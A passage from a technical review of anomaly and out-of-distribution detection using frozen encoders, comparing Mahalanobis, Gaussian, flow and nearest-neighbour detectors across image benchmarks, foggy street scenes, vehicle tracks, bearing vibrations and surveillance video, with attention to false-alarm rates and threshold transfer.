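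Yeom and colleagues don't report how far the embeddings moved, so we can't calculate a false-positive rate from these numbers. The clean result is also fragile, because the frozen encoder's $R^2$ over all 26 new tasks was about zero even without noise. Still, the drop on the four tasks is large enough to worry anyone who plans to calibrate a V-JEPA 2 monitor on clean video alone. A Mahalanobis detector will raise an alarm on a harmless blur as often as on a fault that moves the embeddings equally far.

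Training can reduce this sensitivity. After Yeom and colleagues fine-tuned V-JEPA 2 to recover actions, its $R^2$ was 0.84 on clean video, 0.66 with strong noise and 0.56 in the worst condition. Noise barely affected a pixel-predicting model trained on the same simulator's videos, even without that extra objective. Either encoder might cause fewer false alarms in a dusty factory, though this too is uncertain because the small network uses only the directions that help it recover actions, while a Mahalanobis distance also includes the others.

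Prediction error might help with some of these harmless changes. A constant blur affects both the predictor's input and the image that follows, so much of its effect could cancel out. Random noise differs from frame to frame, so it can't cancel this way. Ward and colleagues warn that their world-model monitor may raise false alarms when, for example, the background changes colour. Adding examples of harmless blur to both the fitting data and the calibration set would make either score more tolerant, but a camera that is slowly going out of focus would then go undetected.

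## Benchmarks of frozen encoders on images and text

A robot experiment usually tests one or two encoders, so a poor result could come from the encoder or from the score. Image and text benchmarks can separate these causes, because researchers can run the same detectors with dozens of frozen encoders on the same public datasets.

The shifts in these benchmarks are less informative. Most are changes of dataset, where researchers fit the detector to one collection and test it on another. Collections are called *near-OOD* or *far-OOD* depending on how closely they resemble the ID data, but this ordering is rough, and researchers can't set the size of the shift as they can by doubling a torso mass. Two collections can also differ in cameras, cropping and compression, which may make detection look easier than it is. In *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026), a novelty score based on frozen V-JEPA 2 had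 an average precision of 0.89 across datasets but only 0.29, close to chance, within one dataset. Few of the encoders are world models, so these benchmarks provide almost no evidence about actions or dynamics.

### Two label-free scores on larger and larger encoders

Barkley and colleagues tested 59 combinations of encoder and task, 51 with images and 8 with text. They compared a single Gaussian with ReSCOPED, their diffusion-based score, neither of which used labels. The Gaussian summarises the ID embeddings as a whole, while ReSCOPED is local, so the two could easily give different results.

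The table gives AUROCs for three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and three sizes of the language model Qwen3 (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters):

| ID data and OOD data | Score | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Gaussian | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| | ReSCOPED | 0.864 | 0.919 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Gaussian | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| | ReSCOPED | 0.994 | 0.968 | 0.969 |
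| ImageNet-200, SSB-hard | Gaussian | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| | ReSCOPED | 0.617 | 0.829 | 0.855 |
| ImageNet-200, NINCO | Gaussian | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |
| | ReSCOPED | 0.612 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
| CLINC150, unsupported requests | Gaussian | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.903 |
| | ReSCOPED | 0.856 | 0.861 | 0.900 |
| SST, other texts | Gaussian | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.951 |
| | ReSCOPED | 0.764 | 0.876 | 0.949 |

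CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains house numbers. SSB-hard and NINCO contain photographs of things that resemble the ImageNet classes but don't belong to them. CLINC150 contains requests to a digital assistant, and SST contains sentences from film reviews.

The Gaussian and ReSCOPED scores both generally improve as the encoder gets larger, and the gap between them shrinks. On ImageNet-200, the average gap falls from 0.093 with the small encoder to 0.037 with the medium one and 0.005 with the largest. The Gaussian is ahead at the small size and ReSCOPED at the medium size, so neither is consistently better. The ImageNet-200 results matter most for this comparison because the nine easier image pairs average 0.984 even with the small DINOv3, which leaves little room for a gap.

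A larger or newer encoder does not make every shift easier to detect. House numbers became slightly harder to distinguish from CIFAR-10 with larger DINOv3 models. Among medium-sized encoders, the Gaussian's AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 0.952 with DINOv2 but 0.923 with DINOv3, even though DINOv3 was far better on the house numbers (0.990 versus 0.829). On the film reviews, the Gaussian scored 0.965 with BERT, a much older language model than Qwen3, which was higher than with any of the three Qwen3 models.

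The improvement doesn't seem to come from the embeddings becoming more Gaussian. In the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test, the ID embeddings spread out more as the encoder grew, but the OOD embeddings moved outwards even further.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the shift, ReSCOPED reached 0.943 on the large frozen DINOv3. This is about as good as the fine-tuned encoders, although researchers had previously argued that near-OOD detection needs an encoder fine-tuned on labelled data. However, ReSCOPED needs a second network with about 8 million parameters. Its noise level was also chosen by testing on a known shift, house numbers against celebrity faces, but this probably matters little because a broad range of noise levels worked about equally well. If the encoder is strong enough for ReSCOPED and the Gaussian to score the same, the Gaussian is easier to use.

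### The same distance on many kinds of encoder

Janiak and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion after testing more than 20 image encoders. They used ImageNet's 1,000 classes as in-distribution data and five other datasets as shifted data. Their main detector uses a separate mean for each class and one covariance shared by all classes, as in Lee and colleagues' method.

They report the miss rate (one minus the TPR) at a false-positive rate of 5%, which is the share of OOD images that pass as normal when 95% of ID images do. Averaged over the five collections, it ranged from 25% with the best encoder to 57% with the worst.

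The most relevant comparison for a JEPA is between two encoders of similar size that learned without class labels. DINOv2 and EVA-02 classify ImageNet about equally well (83.0% and 82.0%), but the Mahalanobis detector missed 34% of OOD images with DINOv2 and 53% with EVA-02, so a monitor's designer can't choose an encoder by its accuracy on another task. The 34% for DINOv2 is an average, and the miss rate ranged from 1.4% on nature photographs to 77% on SSB-hard.

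Two properties of the ID embeddings largely accounted for the differences between encoders. One is the *local intrinsic dimensionality*, which measures how many directions the embeddings vary in around a typical point. Let $r_j(z)$ be the distance from $z$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. With $k$ neighbours (they used 50), the estimate is

$$m(z) = -\left[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j(z)}{r_k(z)}\right]^{-1}.$$

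On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside it, and on a flat surface it quadruples the number. In many dimensions nearly all the neighbours lie close to the outer edge, so the ratios are close to 1, their logarithms are close to 0 and $m$ is large.

The other property is the *spectral slope* within classes. Janiak and colleagues subtract each class mean, compute the variances along the principal components, and fit a straight line to their logarithms:

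$$\log\lambda_i \approx a + s\,i .$$

If $s$ is −0.01, each component has about 1% less variance than the one before, and the last of 768 components has about 1/2,100 of the variance of the first. A steeper slope means the variation within a class is concentrated in fewer directions.

Encoders with a low product $m\lvert s\rvert$ tended to have low miss rates. So a good encoder can have a high local dimensionality $m$ or a steep slope $s$, but preferably not both. An operator with only unlabelled recordings can compute $m$ but not this version of $s$, which requires class labels.

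The product is less reliable for tuning a detector. Janiak and colleagues also used it to choose how strongly to normalise the embeddings, but the best setting was usually the one with the *highest* product. They explain that a pattern across encoders need not hold within one encoder. To explain why the product works, they related the same kind of geometry to how much the score varies among ID images. The median rank correlation between their formula and that variation was only about 0.54, even though they had fitted the formula separately to each encoder. The geometry evidently matters, but nobody has yet found a measure of it that could certify an encoder for use in a monitor.

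### Why the two studies mostly agree

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures, because the same performance can look strong as an AUROC and weak as a miss rate. If ID and OOD scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the large DINOv3, with an AUROC of 0.908, would miss about 41% of the NINCO images at a 5% false-positive rate. Janiak and colleagues measured a miss rate of 42% with DINOv2. The encoders, detectors and ID data differ, so the close match is partly luck.

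They also asked different things of the encoders. Barkley and colleagues mostly enlarged encoders within one family, while Janiak and colleagues mostly compared families. Where the tables of Janiak and colleagues include several sizes of roughly the same encoder, the larger ones do better:

| Encoder family | Detector | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Mahalanobis | 51.0% | 35.7% | 25.3% |
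| | Relative Mahalanobis | 44.9% | 37.6% | 26.9% |
| EVA-02 | Mahalanobis | 42.2% | 40.8% | 37.0% |
| | Relative Mahalanobis | 44.3% | 40.3% | 32.6% |
| CLIP | Mahalanobis | not tested | 33.5% | 29.7% |
| | Relative Mahalanobis | not tested | 32.5% | 29.3% |

These are average miss rates for encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet labels. The relative version subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian fitted without classes.

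The results conflict more on whether the choice of detector stops mattering as encoders grow. The gap between the two detectors shrinks with size for ViT, but for EVA-02 it is widest at the largest size. Barkley and colleagues found convergence in DINOv3 and Qwen3, but it may not hold for every model family, and it covers only two scores. Running the label-free Gaussian on all the encoders in the other study would test this directly. Janiak and colleagues included that score in their analysis and found that it depends mainly on the overall shape of the cloud of in-distribution features, whereas the relative version depends on the shape within classes.

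### When embeddings vary too much in length

The Mahalanobis distance works much better with some encoders than with others, and Müller and Hein traced much of the difference to the length of the embeddings. In the encoders where it did poorly, the lengths varied far more than they would under a Gaussian, both within classes and between them.

A rough calculation shows the effect of variation in embedding length. Suppose embeddings of 1,024 numbers follow a standard Gaussian, and each embedding is then scaled up or down by a random factor with a standard deviation of 10%. After refitting the covariance, the 5% alarm threshold on the squared distance rises from about 1,100 to about 1,380. The average ID score is still 1,024, so a shift must now add about 360 to reach the threshold, compared with 76 before. The displacement required rises from about 9 to about 19 standard deviations.

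Mahalanobis++, which divides every embedding by its length, reduced the average miss rate across 44 image encoders from 42.5% to 34.9%. One encoder's miss rate fell far more than the average, from 95.5% to 44.5%, but the average reduction across the other 43 was still about 6.6 points.

Normalisation reduced the average miss rate with SwinV2-B, the encoder that Müller and Hein examined most closely, from 41.6% to 26.7%, and the miss rate on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. It also brought the individual classes closer to the shared covariance, and a measure of how much their variances differ from it fell from 0.26 to 0.12. False alarms became more evenly spread, with the ID images rejected at the 5% threshold coming from 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634.

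The uneven lengths had also caused the ordinary detector to miss artificial images that should be easy to detect, such as noise or a single colour. It was tested on 17 kinds of these images and failed a test if it missed more than a tenth of them. It failed 10 tests with SwinV2 and 14 with a CLIP encoder. After normalisation, it passed all 17 with both encoders.

Three of the 44 encoders did slightly worse after normalisation. Two of them came from a training recipe that already produces embedding lengths close to those expected under a Gaussian, so normalisation had little to correct. DINOv2 is similar, and normalisation raised its miss rate from 33.8% to 34.5% in tests by Janiak and colleagues. An operator can check for a length mismatch without shifted data by drawing random vectors from the fitted Gaussian and comparing their lengths with those of held-out ID embeddings.

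Müller and Hein's results also complicate the idea that larger encoders solve the problem:

| Encoder | Ordinary Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2, medium | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2, large | 27.8% | 18.8% |
| SwinV2, medium | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| SwinV2, large | 41.8% | 24.7% |

The larger encoder has a lower miss rate only after normalisation. Its embeddings probably contain more useful information, but the ordinary distance doesn't capture it.

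The encoder seems to matter more than the detector, but the detector still matters. With Mahalanobis++, the miss rate ranges from 17.7% to 52.5% across the 44 encoders, a difference of about 35 points. On SwinV2-L, switching from the ordinary Mahalanobis distance to the normalised one lowers the miss rate by 17 points and adds almost no computation.

All these miss rates come from detectors that use class labels. The argument about length also applies to a single Gaussian, but Müller and Hein didn't test one. Later detectors of this kind often rely even more on classes. *MahaVar*, for example, also uses the variance of an embedding's distances to the class means, because an ID image tends to be close to one class and far from the rest. A monitor fitted to unlabelled walking data has no classes to use. There is even less evidence on GMMs. Müller and Hein wrote in 2025 that nobody had made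 them work as add-on detectors at the scale of ImageNet, and Barkley and colleagues didn't try one.

### LeJEPA embeddings are not isotropic

SIGReg should in principle prevent such problems, but Das and Chaudhari (2026) showed in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that it pushes embeddings only weakly towards a standard Gaussian.

In one experiment, batches of 256 64-dimensional embeddings were confined to a 48-dimensional subspace and adjusted by gradient descent to minimize the SIGReg penalty. The statistical test inside SIGReg accepted every batch as a standard Gaussian. When the subspace had only 32 dimensions, the test still accepted 90% of batches.

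The reason is that SIGReg looks at one random line at a time. If the embeddings fill $r$ of $d$ dimensions evenly, with the total variance unchanged, their variance along a random line differs from 1 by a typical amount of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}},$$

which is about 0.10 for 48 of 64 dimensions. But a variance estimated from 256 samples has a random error of about $\sqrt{2/256}$, or 0.09, so the missing dimensions look like sampling noise. Adding more lines doesn't help, because neither number depends on how many there are. A batch of 1,024 halves the error, and SIGReg then rejects the 48-dimensional batches.

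Das and Chaudhari adjusted those batches deliberately, so they also measured a trained encoder with the *participation ratio*,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal components. It equals the number of dimensions if the variance is the same in all of them. For the earlier example with variances of 4 and 0.25, it is only 1.12 out of 2. An encoder trained with SIGReg on small photographs had a ratio of 22.6 out of 64 after 40 rounds of training and 40.0 after 200.

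A fitted covariance corrects for unequal variances, but a second departure may be harder to correct. In a standard Gaussian, length and direction are independent, but in LeJEPA embeddings the length depends on the direction. LeJEPA learns from several altered views of each image and penalises disagreement between their embeddings. If the views of image $i$ share the length $\rho_i$ and their directions disagree by $D_i$, the penalty is proportional to

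$$\sum_i \rho_i^2 D_i .$$

Suppose two images have disagreements of 1 and 4, and the available squared lengths are also 1 and 4. Giving the shorter length to the image with more disagreement makes the sum of products 1 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 8, while the opposite assignment makes it 1 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 17. Training minimizes this sum, so it gives shorter embeddings to ambiguous images, such as those with a partly hidden animal. Das and Chaudhari didn't test whether embedding length still depends on ambiguity after a detector whitens the embeddings, so the effect on a Mahalanobis score is unclear.

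Where a monitor reads the embedding also matters. LeJEPA applies SIGReg to the output of a *projector*, a small network on top of the main encoder (the *backbone*). On a measure of distance from a standard Gaussian, *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) reports 0.0049 for the projector's output and 0.2534 for the backbone's features, about 50 times as much. People commonly use the backbone's features for other tasks, but a monitor that reads them shouldn't take its threshold from a chi-square table.

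### An alarm based on length alone

Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with PolarReg, a penalty that pushes the lengths of embeddings towards those of a standard Gaussian and their directions towards an even spread, but lets length and direction depend on each other. They expected images unlike the training data to get short embeddings, since ambiguous images do.

The study tested this on an encoder trained with PolarReg on ImageNet, whose embeddings have 256 dimensions. If the embeddings follow a standard Gaussian, their typical length is 16, and 5% are shorter than about 14.8. A detector could then use 14.8 as its threshold without any calibration data. However, the study reports only AUROCs, so it doesn't show whether the false-positive rate at that threshold is 5%.

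| Change to ImageNet photographs | Milder version | AUROC | Stronger version | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 1 pixel | 0.50 | 4 pixels | 0.76 |
| Reduced contrast | to 50% | 0.50 | to 10% | 0.76 |
| Averaging over square blocks | 4 × 4 pixels | 0.90 | 8 × 8 pixels | 0.99 |

This is some of the most direct evidence from an encoder benchmark on how the size of a change affects detection, because the kind of change stays fixed while its size varies. The stronger version is easier to detect in all three cases, as the theory predicts for a shift that moves embeddings steadily outwards. The blur and contrast results also show that detecting a change at one size does not guarantee detecting it at a smaller one, since the AUROC drops from 0.76 to exactly chance. Two sizes per change are too few to find where detection begins.

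The same test gave AUROCs of 0.80 for galaxies, 0.81 for aerial photographs, 0.82 for chest X-rays, 0.91 for abdominal scans and 0.95 for images of the retina. Photographs averaged over 8 × 8 blocks were easier to detect than images of galaxies, although most people would call the galaxies the bigger change.

A detector that treats long embeddings as abnormal would fail on the unusual images here, because their embeddings are short. A Mahalanobis detector behaves this way if the ID embeddings are centred on zero with equal spread in every direction, since the distance is then proportional to the embedding's length. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of 0.95 into 0.05, so such a detector would rank nearly every retina image as more normal than a typical ImageNet photograph. A detector fitted to one robot's recordings is less vulnerable, because its mean probably lies well away from zero. The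 risk still justifies a two-sided check that raises an alarm for unusually small distances as well as large ones.

Embedding length also varies with ambiguity in normal images. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings was right 76.7% of the time on all ImageNet test images and 91.8% of the time on the 10% with the longest embeddings. Some false alarms would therefore come from normal scenes that are cluttered or partly hidden, which are common in warehouse footage.

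### Changes that the encoder was trained to ignore

The failures on mild blur and contrast probably come from how the encoder was trained. It had to match altered views that included copies with randomly changed contrast and copies blurred by up to 2 pixels. A one-pixel blur is well inside that range. Das and Chaudhari suggest that the encoder became invariant to such changes, so they hardly affect the length.

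Comparing blur with block averaging supports this. Averaging over 4 × 4 blocks spreads each pixel's light over about the same distance as a one-pixel blur, but the AUROC is 0.90 for block averaging and 0.50 for blur. Training included blur but not block averaging. Block averaging also adds sharp edges, unlike blur, so invariance may not fully explain the difference.

A length test could also miss a change that a full density model would catch, if the embedding changed direction without getting shorter, but there is similar evidence from density models. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) fitted diffusion models to the embeddings of several encoders, then corrupted in-distribution images and measured how far the scores moved. DINOv2 was the best encoder for detecting unfamiliar kinds of object but barely detected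 the corruptions, an insensitivity the study attributes to DINOv2's training. CLIP was best when the whole domain changed, but it also did poorly on corruptions.

This limits what we can conclude from the DINOv3 results. Barkley and colleagues tested changes of dataset, where an encoder benefits from recognising objects regardless of image quality. The same invariance would make it harder for a monitor to detect a lens going out of focus, and using a larger encoder might make this worse.

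Using several encoders can catch some of the shifts that a single encoder misses. On ID images, the rank correlations between the scores of different encoders were only 0.17 to 0.39, so each encoder adds information that the others lack. However, each additional encoder requires another network pass, and each score needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall false-positive rate at its target.

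An operator can look for these blind spots before deployment. The augmentations listed in an encoder's training recipe are changes the encoder may ignore. The operator can also blur or darken normal recordings in small steps to see how large a change must be before the alarm sounds. But artificial corruptions can't imitate a heavier torso or a worn joint.

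## Tests on recordings from driving, machinery and surveillance cameras

Real recordings of the same healthy machine differ in many ways at once, because the oil warms up, the light changes or someone knocks the camera. A blurred copy of a normal recording differs from the original in only one known way, and a simulator also leaves out most of this variation. Zhao's walker moves over the same floor under the same lighting in every episode, so the fact that a threshold still works in the next episode is weak evidence that it would still work on a real robot a month later.

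The main reason to test on recorded data is that they include this drift in normal conditions. The studies below are still offline tests on stored recordings, some with artificial faults added. Nobody had to act on an alarm, and none of the studies reports on a monitor in service.

### Street scenes in two strengths of fog

Keser and colleagues fitted driving monitors to Cityscapes, a collection of street images from German cities, and used its validation images as fresh ID data. They took frozen encoders from four pretrained models: CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions; DINO and DINOv2, which are self-supervised; and Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions. With each encoder, they compared a one-class SVM, a GMM, a normalising flow and cosine similarity to the mean embedding.

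One test adds artificial fog to the Cityscapes images at two strengths, with the intensity setting four times as high for the dense fog as for the light fog. The table gives the share of foggy images that pass as normal at a 5% false-positive rate, for one version of each encoder:

| Encoder | Fog | Similarity to mean | One-class SVM | GMM | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | light | 77% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
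| | dense | 31% | 32% | 26% | 21% |
| DINO | light | 72% | 68% | 72% | 52% |
| | dense | 34% | 24% | 35% | 9% |
| DINOv2 | light | 89% | 84% | 89% | 83% |
| | dense | 76% | 72% | 73% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO | light | 84% | 86% | 79% | 36% |
| | dense | 38% | 32% | 17% | 0% |

Dense fog is easier to detect than light fog in all 16 combinations, as the theory predicts. But in 15 of the 16, the detector misses more than half of the images with light fog. Grounding DINO with a GMM misses 17% of images with dense fog and 79% of those with light fog, so testing it only in dense fog would underestimate how many lightly foggy images it misses.

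The flow does best in every row. The GMM does no better than similarity to the mean with DINO, and only slightly better with DINOv2. The GMM may have too little training data, since the Cityscapes training set has 2,975 images and a single full covariance matrix for a 768-dimensional embedding has 295,296 distinct entries.

The team also tested real weather, unfamiliar objects and a different country. The real weather comes from ACDC, a collection that pairs each bad-weather image with a clear one from the same place, and for these tests the team fitted the monitor to ACDC's clear images. Each cell gives the miss rate of the GMM, then that of the flow:

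| Shift | CLIP | DINO | DINOv2 | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real fog | 6%, 4% | 35%, 35% | 63%, 46% | 16%, 8% |
| Night | 13%, 23% | 48%, 27% | 31%, 31% | 10%, 2% |
| Rain | 26%, 22% | 52%, 58% | 71%, 58% | 60%, 35% |
| Snow | 5%, 3% | 38%, 34% | 49%, 28% | 24%, 4% |
| Real objects on the road | 23%, 37% | 45%, 59% | 39%, 46% | 32%, 16% |
| Artificially inserted objects | 53%, 43% | 59%, 65% | 71%, 69% | 58%, 2% |
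| Indian roads | 0%, 0% | 12%, 7% | 0%, 0% | 1%, 0% |

No encoder is best at everything. CLIP detects most real bad weather but misses about half of the inserted objects. Grounding DINO with a flow misses 2% of the inserted objects and 16% of the real ones. A generative model painted the inserted objects into the images, so the flow might be detecting traces of the editing. This is a guess, but it is a reason to trust the 16% miss rate more than the 2%.

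Rain is hard to detect with most of the encoders because ACDC's rainy images mostly show wet roads after the rain has stopped. Grounding DINO detected all of a separate set of artificial images with raindrops on the lens. DINOv2 did poorly in most weather, which fits its known insensitivity to image corruptions, even though its training data included both Cityscapes and ACDC.

Broad pretraining helped. When the team used autoencoders trained only on Cityscapes as encoders, every detector missed between 81% and 90% of the artificial rain. A JEPA trained on the same few thousand images might do better, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

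These miss rates don't show whether a threshold transfers. The team set each threshold on the same ID images it used to count false positives, so the false-positive rate is 5% by construction. Their proposed monitor also uses a few shifted examples to help choose the threshold, which a strict one-class detector can't do.

They did check whether the score is related to how accurately another network performs. They took a network trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel of a street scene and ran it on the Indian images. The average overlap between the predicted and true regions was 43.6% on all the images and 49.4% on the quarter that the flow rated most similar to Cityscapes. The gain is modest but useful, because an alarm at the usual threshold would flag almost every Indian image and so couldn't separate the hard ones from the easy ones.

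### Faults in the tracks of other road users

A driving monitor can also use the car's estimates of its surroundings as input. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues, 2026) used laser scans from nuScenes, a public driving dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. A tracking program turned the scans into a track for each nearby road user, giving its position, speed and heading twice a second.

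Their JEPA hides four time steps of a track and predicts their embeddings from the rest. Its tiny encoder has about 450,000 trainable parameters and produces 32 numbers per time step. To get one vector per track, they took the largest value of each number over time. This preserves a brief spike that averaging would dilute, but it can lose a brief dip.

They fitted three detectors to the embeddings of 18,253 training tracks. The *local outlier factor* (LOF) compares how crowded the surroundings of a point are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. *Angle-based outlier detection* (ABOD) relies on the fact that, seen from an outlier, the other points all lie in roughly the same direction. The third detector was a GMM with five components. The test used 3,841 normal tracks and an altered copy of each, in which the speed at a single time step was about 5 metres per second too high:

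| Detector | AUROC on raw tracks | AUROC on embeddings | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABOD | 0.594 | 0.877 | 52.9% | 23.4% |
| LOF | 0.521 | 0.861 | 53.9% | 27.1% |
| GMM | 0.698 | 0.791 | 38.8% | 11.4% |

The last two columns are for the embeddings. All three detectors did better on embeddings than on raw tracks, but the GMM fell from best to worst of the three. ABOD and LOF are practically tied, since retraining the encoder changed their AUROCs by 0.03 to 0.04.

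Fertig and colleagues' description of the framework as functional within a strict false-alarm budget seems generous. The nuScenes test scenes contain 50 minutes of driving and 3,841 tracks, so a 1% false-positive rate means about 38 false alarms, or one every 80 seconds. At that rate, the framework misses roughly three-quarters of the faults.

The thresholds actually used were looser for some detectors than for others. When half of the test tracks are faulty, the false-positive rate can be calculated from accuracy and the F1 score. The reported averages imply rates of about 3% for LOF, 5% for the GMM and 10% for ABOD, so the F1 scores alone are a poor way to compare the detectors.

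The team also varied the size of the error, adding 2.5, 5 or 7.5 metres per second. The LOF scores rose steadily as the error grew, which supports the predicted ordering. But the team plotted the scores without giving detection rates, so we don't know how many of the smaller errors an alarm would catch.

A much simpler monitor might do as well on these faults. The altered track gains 5 metres per second in half a second, then loses it just as fast. That takes an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, about as strong as a car's hardest braking. A rule against implausible acceleration might catch many such errors, and so might comparing the reported speed with the distance covered. Running the same three general-purpose detectors on raw tracks doesn't test either check.

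### Bearings, and an encoder that was probably untrained

*Zero-Shot Detection of Elastic Transient Morphology Across Physical Systems* (Sánchez Andreu, January 2026) reported that an encoder trained on glitches (brief instrument disturbances) in gravitational-wave detectors could apparently detect wear in industrial bearings without retraining. The proposed explanation was that both kinds of signal come from elastic waves in solid parts.

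The test used vibration recordings from three NASA runs in which bearings ran until they failed. The method turned the vibrations into spectrograms, which show how strong each frequency is over time, and the frozen encoder mapped each spectrogram window to 1,280 numbers. A Mahalanobis detector with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage learned normal operation from the first 100 recordings of each run, or the first 200 in one run. Its threshold was the 99.9th percentile of the scores for those recordings, for a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1%.

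The same network design pretrained on ordinary photographs did far worse. The paper measured how selectively extreme scores appeared late in a bearing's life, and the gravitational-wave encoder scored about 860 on this measure, compared with about 2 for the photograph encoder. This looked like good evidence that training on gravitational-wave data had taught the encoder something about elastic waves.

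In August, Sánchez Andreu withdrew that interpretation in a revised version, retitled *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems*. The audit found that the embeddings credited to gravitational-wave training have the characteristics of those from an untrained network, one that still has its random starting weights. This kind of mistake is easy to make because some software can skip saved weights whose names don't match those in the network and continue running. The network will still produce embeddings that look reasonable.

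The false-positive rates were a second problem. On later normal recordings, the threshold set for a 0.1% rate produced rates of 0.05% to 16.6% with one encoder and 2.05% to 4.57% with another. A monitor that checks one window a second would raise about 86 false alarms a day at 0.1% and more than 14,000 at 16.6%.

Setting the threshold on the fitting data explains part of this. But that mistake alone should push every rate above the target, and one rate was half the target. Differences between the recordings probably contributed too. A bearing also starts to wear in its first hours, so a run to failure has no clear boundary between normal ageing and the start of a fault.

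Unequal false-positive rates can make two similar encoders look very different. Suppose detectors built on the two encoders both raise an alarm on 40% of the windows from a worn bearing, but one has a false-positive rate of 0.05% and the other 4%. With the first detector, alarms are 800 times as common on the worn bearing as on a healthy one, and with the second, only 10 times. Most of that difference could disappear if both thresholds were set to give the same false-positive rate on held-out normal data.

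Sánchez Andreu also criticised the original work for defining each bearing's normal period as a fraction of its lifetime. Nobody knows the lifetime until the bearing has failed, so a real monitor couldn't use this definition.

With matched false-positive rates, the apparently untrained network still separated some late-life recordings strongly from normal ones. For the most extreme scores, it could outperform both the photograph encoder and a set of ten classical vibration measurements. According to the audit, whether this holds on other machines is an open question that needs a new study with a plan registered in advance.

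An encoder with random weights can work here because it is still a fixed function that gives different vectors to different spectrograms, and the density model learns which vectors are normal for this bearing. Successful detection is therefore poor evidence that an encoder has learned any physics. A copy of the encoder with random weights is an easy control to run, and it would be just as informative for Zhao's walker, where a fallen robot might stand out in almost any embedding.

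### A detector moved to another camera

In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) deliberately tested detectors across locations. The audit used four public collections of surveillance video: two of walkways at one university (Ped1 and Ped2), one of a campus avenue, and ShanghaiTech, which covers many scenes on another campus. The unusual events include a bicycle on a footpath and a person running. Using frozen CLIP, DINOv2 and two older image networks, Rashidi fitted a detector to the normal frames of one collection and tested it on the labelled frames of all four.

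Averaged over the four encoders, the AUROCs on the three collections that both detectors covered were:

| Detector | Same collection | Different collection | Worst single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.704 | 0.497 | 0.354 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.707 | 0.505 | 0.374 |

With ShanghaiTech included, the nearest-neighbour average fell from 0.704 to 0.499. The two scores work very differently, so their agreement suggests that the embeddings or the change of scene caused the drop, and that a better distance formula probably wouldn't fix it.

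The 0.497 measures how well the detector separates unusual frames from ordinary ones recorded by the same new camera, not whether it can tell the new camera from the old one. Suppose the new background adds 50 to every frame's score, changes in the light add or subtract 10, and a bicycle adds 3. The detector then correctly scores every frame as unfamiliar, but it ranks the frames mostly by their light.

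Rashidi concludes that such a detector does not even flag distribution shift reliably once the background changes, but the audit didn't test that claim. *Asleep at the Wheel* comes closer to testing it. Its novelty score is the error of a small predictor trained on frozen V-JEPA 2 embeddings of nuScenes. The score separated nuScenes clips from clips in two other driving datasets with an AUROC of 0.965. Within nuScenes, its AUROC for finding clips worth a reviewer's time was only 0.533, while a nearest-neighbour score reached 0.629.

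Those embeddings did contain some of the information. A simple classifier trained on labelled clips had an average precision of 0.50 on the nuScenes test, compared with 0.30 for the nearest-neighbour score and 0.24 for chance. The sample was small, with 20 positive clips out of 83. Still, the difference between two datasets seems large enough to dominate an unsupervised score, while the events that matter to a reviewer seem to take up a small part of the embedding that can be identified only with labels.

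The false alarms would be a problem even without a change of camera. With the threshold low enough to catch 90% of the unusual frames, at 10 frames per second, the median was 26,406 false alarms per hour on the same collection, or 73% of all frames. On a different collection it was 32,456, or about 90%, which is what random scores would give. No guard could work with either rate, even though neighbouring frames would merge into fewer separate incidents.

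A high score on the collection a detector was fitted to did not predict a high score on other collections. DINOv2 had the highest score within a single collection (0.901 on Ped2) but also the largest average drop when tested on others. Scores also depended on the direction of transfer, with detectors fitted to Ped2 averaging 0.384 on ShanghaiTech and those fitted to ShanghaiTech averaging 0.589 on Ped2. Only detectors fitted to ShanghaiTech averaged above 0.5 on all three other collections, perhaps because its many scenes make the model of normality less specific to one background. The benefit is small, though, with averages of 0.54 to 0.59.

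### When normal data move

In all three fields, normal embeddings can form a compact region at one site or in one session and lie elsewhere in the next. The Mahalanobis distance makes this worse in one respect, because it is most sensitive in directions where the fitting data hardly vary. A fixed camera's background hardly varies, so a harmless change to it can produce a very large distance.

Actual false-alarm rates normally differ somewhat from their targets, even without drift. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) tuned two monitors on 400 data streams to run for an average of 200,000 rounds before a false alarm. On 500 new streams from the same source, the monitors averaged 153,625 and 191,621 rounds. The larger shortfall is 23%, whereas the worst bearing result was 166 times its target. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover cases like the bearing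 one, because drift breaks exchangeability.

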